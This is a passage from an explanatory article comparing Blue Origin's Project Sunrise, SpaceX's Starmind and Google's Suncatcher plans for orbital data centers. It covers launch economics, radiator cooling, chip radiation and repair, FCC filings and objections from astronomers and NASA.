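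The assumption of 10 kg per kilowatt is optimistic. A 120 kW rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes on Earth, or more than 11 kg per kilowatt, without solar panels or radiators. Engineers could remove a lot of metal from the rack, but if the whole satellite weighed 20 kg per kilowatt, the last column would rise to $14,000.

SpaceX is relying on Starship, a rocket with two stages that are both meant to be reused. It expects such rockets to deliver millions of tonnes to orbit a year, according to its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). Blue Origin's New Glenn is at a disadvantage because it discards its second stage on every flight. The application gives New Glenn's capacity as 70 tonnes, which matches the planned 9x4 version, not the one that has flown.

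Even with the 9x4, launching all 51,600 Sunrise satellites would take almost 1,500 launches if each satellite weighed 2 tonnes, or about 30 years at 50 launches a year. The first ones would wear out long before the last ones were launched. The figure of 51,600 is best read as an upper limit that means Blue Origin won't have to return to the FCC for permission to add more.

Advocates disagree about when data centers in orbit will become cheaper than those on the ground. Bezos told the Turin conference it would happen "in the next couple of decades", while Forethought quotes Musk as expecting it within two or three years. Bezos's estimate is much easier to believe at current launch prices.

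### Heat, radiation and repair

It is a common mistake to think that cooling is easy in space because space is cold. A vacuum is what keeps coffee hot in a thermos flask. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can lose it only by radiating it as infrared light. The heat a surface gives off is

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, ε is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect one, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), A is the area in square meters and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 320 kelvins (47 °C), a good radiator gives off about 535 watts per square meter from each side. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so 100 kW of computing needs a two-sided radiator of about 94 square meters. The radiator has to be somewhat larger than that because the Earth warms it.

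That is less than half the area of the solar panels the same satellite needs, so heat doesn't rule the idea out. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so hotter radiators can be much smaller. At 87 °C they give off 60% more heat from the same area, if the chips can tolerate it. The hard part is building light radiators and pumping heat into them for years without a leak. The International Space Station's main cooling system removes about 70 kW, less than one Blackwell rack produces.

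Radiation can flip bits in memory or slowly damage a chip. Google's team tested one of its AI chips, a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in a proton beam. The memory began to behave irregularly at nearly three times the dose the team expected over five years behind shielding. No chip failed permanently at up to 20 times the expected dose.

This is encouraging for ordinary chips in low orbits. But Google's design assumed an altitude of about 650 km, and Sunrise would go up to 1,800 km, where the inner Van Allen belt makes the radiation dose much higher. Blue Origin could avoid the problem by mostly using the lower part of its range, though that part is also the most crowded. Occasional flipped bits matter less for answering questions than for training, where one wrong number can spread through the whole model.

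Repair may be the hardest of the three to solve. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Technicians on the ground usually replace broken parts within hours or days, but a chip that breaks in orbit stays broken. If 3% of a satellite's working chips failed permanently each year, it would have lost 14% of its chips after five years.

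That would be expensive, because the chips cost much more than the electricity. Losing 10% of them at the start would waste $3,000 per kilowatt, almost as much as the free sunlight saves in five years. Operators can reply that they would replace the chips after about five years anyway because newer ones are much better. They can also add spares and test chips for weeks before launch, which is long enough for most early faults to appear. If every satellite works on its own jobs, a fault in one does not stop the others.

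### SpaceX's and Google's plans

SpaceX asked the FCC on 30 January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites, now called Starmind. They would connect to the ground mainly through Starlink, much as Sunrise would through TeraWave. Starlink already has more than 10,000 satellites, while TeraWave has none, so SpaceX has a big head start on the network connecting its data centers to the ground.

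SpaceX's data center satellites would be 70 to 75 m long, about the length of a Boeing 747, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). In a sample layout that SpaceX gave the FCC in March, about half of them fly in sun-synchronous orbits, with more than 11,000 in a single plane, or one every 4 km. The other half fly in orbits tilted by about 30° and would spend about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. SpaceX would have to give those satellites batteries or switch off their chips in the dark.

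On 25 November the FCC approved part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes. Interim deadlines require SpaceX to have 100,000 satellites working by November 2035 and 500,000 by November 2038. If it only just met the 2035 target, it would have to launch about 365 satellites a day to meet the 2038 one.

Google's Project Suncatcher is much smaller but has already launched its first prototype. Google and the satellite company Planet sent it up on a SpaceX rocket in October, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026). The satellites that New Glenn is due to carry in early 2029 could each have about as much computing capacity as one data center rack. The companies did not say how many would fly.

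| | Project Sunrise | Starmind | Suncatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Blue Origin | SpaceX | Google |
| Satellites | Up to 51,600 | Up to 1 million | Prototypes, with 81 per cluster in the 2025 design |
| Altitude | 500 to 1,800 km | 500 to 1,002 km | About 650 km in the 2025 design |
| Status in early December 2026 | Application pending | Approved in part | First prototype launched |
| Next known date | None | One satellite by November 2033 | Launch on New Glenn in early 2029 |

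Google's approach is the most likely to show soon whether the idea works, because a few satellites are enough to test the cooling, the chips and the links between satellites. The launch contract gives Blue Origin some money and experience with such satellites, even if it never builds Sunrise. Blue Origin would also be helping a competitor, as SpaceX has done for years by launching other companies' broadband satellites.

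### Amazon, SpaceX and the same test for both

Amazon Leo asked the FCC in early March to reject SpaceX's plan. In its petition, quoted in Payload's *SpaceX v. Amazon Heats Up at the FCC*, it called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and "a speculative placeholder". Amazon complained that SpaceX had not specified the satellite's design, a launch schedule or exact orbits within a range 1,500 km wide. FCC chairman Brendan Carr replied on X that Amazon should concentrate on its own late satellites.

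About two weeks later, Blue Origin filed for Project Sunrise. SpaceX promptly sent the FCC a copy of Amazon's petition and asked the agency to apply the same arguments to Blue Origin. Philip Johnston, chief executive of Starcloud, which also wants to build data centers in orbit, called this "one of the funniest responses to an FCC filing of all time", GeekWire reported.

SpaceX had a point, since Sunrise's orbits cover a range 1,300 km wide, its design is unfinished, and Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive the deployment deadlines. By Amazon's standard, the FCC should reject both plans. Accusing Blue Origin of changing its mind is less fair, because Amazon is a separate company. Blue Origin had sent the FCC its own, milder comments on SpaceX's plan. According to SpaceX, Blue Origin accepted that several operators can share low orbits and only wanted the license to state that SpaceX had no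 right to particular orbits under it.

The November decision shows that the FCC does not consider an unfinished design a reason to refuse. But the FCC approved orbits only up to 1,002 km, the top of the sample layout from March, while SpaceX had first asked for orbits up to 2,000 km. This suggests that Blue Origin will get permission more easily for orbits it describes in detail. Unlike Blue Origin, SpaceX could also cite a record of running thousands of satellites.

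### Objections from astronomers and NASA

In comments of 19 May, the American Astronomical Society objected mainly to Sunrise's orbits. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight more than 99% of the time, so it would be visible from many observatories all night, unlike most satellites in low orbits. To fix this by choosing other orbits, Blue Origin would have to give up the constant sunlight that is the reason for the project.

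The society also fears that tens of thousands of warm radiators would brighten the sky in infrared. It worries about harmonics too, which are weak copies of a radio signal at multiples of its frequency. Sunrise would transmit at around 19 GHz, and four times that is 76 GHz, the edge of the astronomy band next to TeraWave's gateway downlink. When the satellites burn up at the end of their lives, they would leave aluminum particles in the upper atmosphere, with effects that scientists don't yet understand well. The society wants the FCC to refuse the application, or at least to wait for an independent study.

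SpaceX faced similar complaints about Starmind. It promised to aim for satellites too faint to see with the naked eye and to deploy them in phases while it monitors the atmosphere. It responded to concerns about crowding by saying that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude. That figure is not very reassuring, because satellites move and many companies want the same sun-synchronous orbits, which all cross near the poles.

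Astronomers may get little help from the FCC. When it approved Starmind in November, the agency ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The environmental law group Earthjustice had asked in July for a single environmental review of all the planned data center satellites. It warns of damage to the ozone layer in its *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). The ruling makes such a review by the FCC unlikely unless a court or Congress orders one.

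The FCC could give NASA's concerns more weight because they are about safety in orbit, which it does regulate. According to Forrester, NASA wrote that Blue Origin had supplied little technical detail and no plan for limiting debris, and that the constellation might restrict when rockets can launch. Blue Origin can answer these concerns by finishing the design and submitting the debris plan, as it told the FCC it would.

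The FCC accepted the Sunrise application for filing on 17 April 2026. In November it approved Starmind, which Smith noted was then the only orbital data center constellation with FCC permission, although five American companies have such plans. The FCC had not published a decision on Sunrise by early December. If it takes as long as it did with SpaceX, Blue Origin will have an answer in January 2027.
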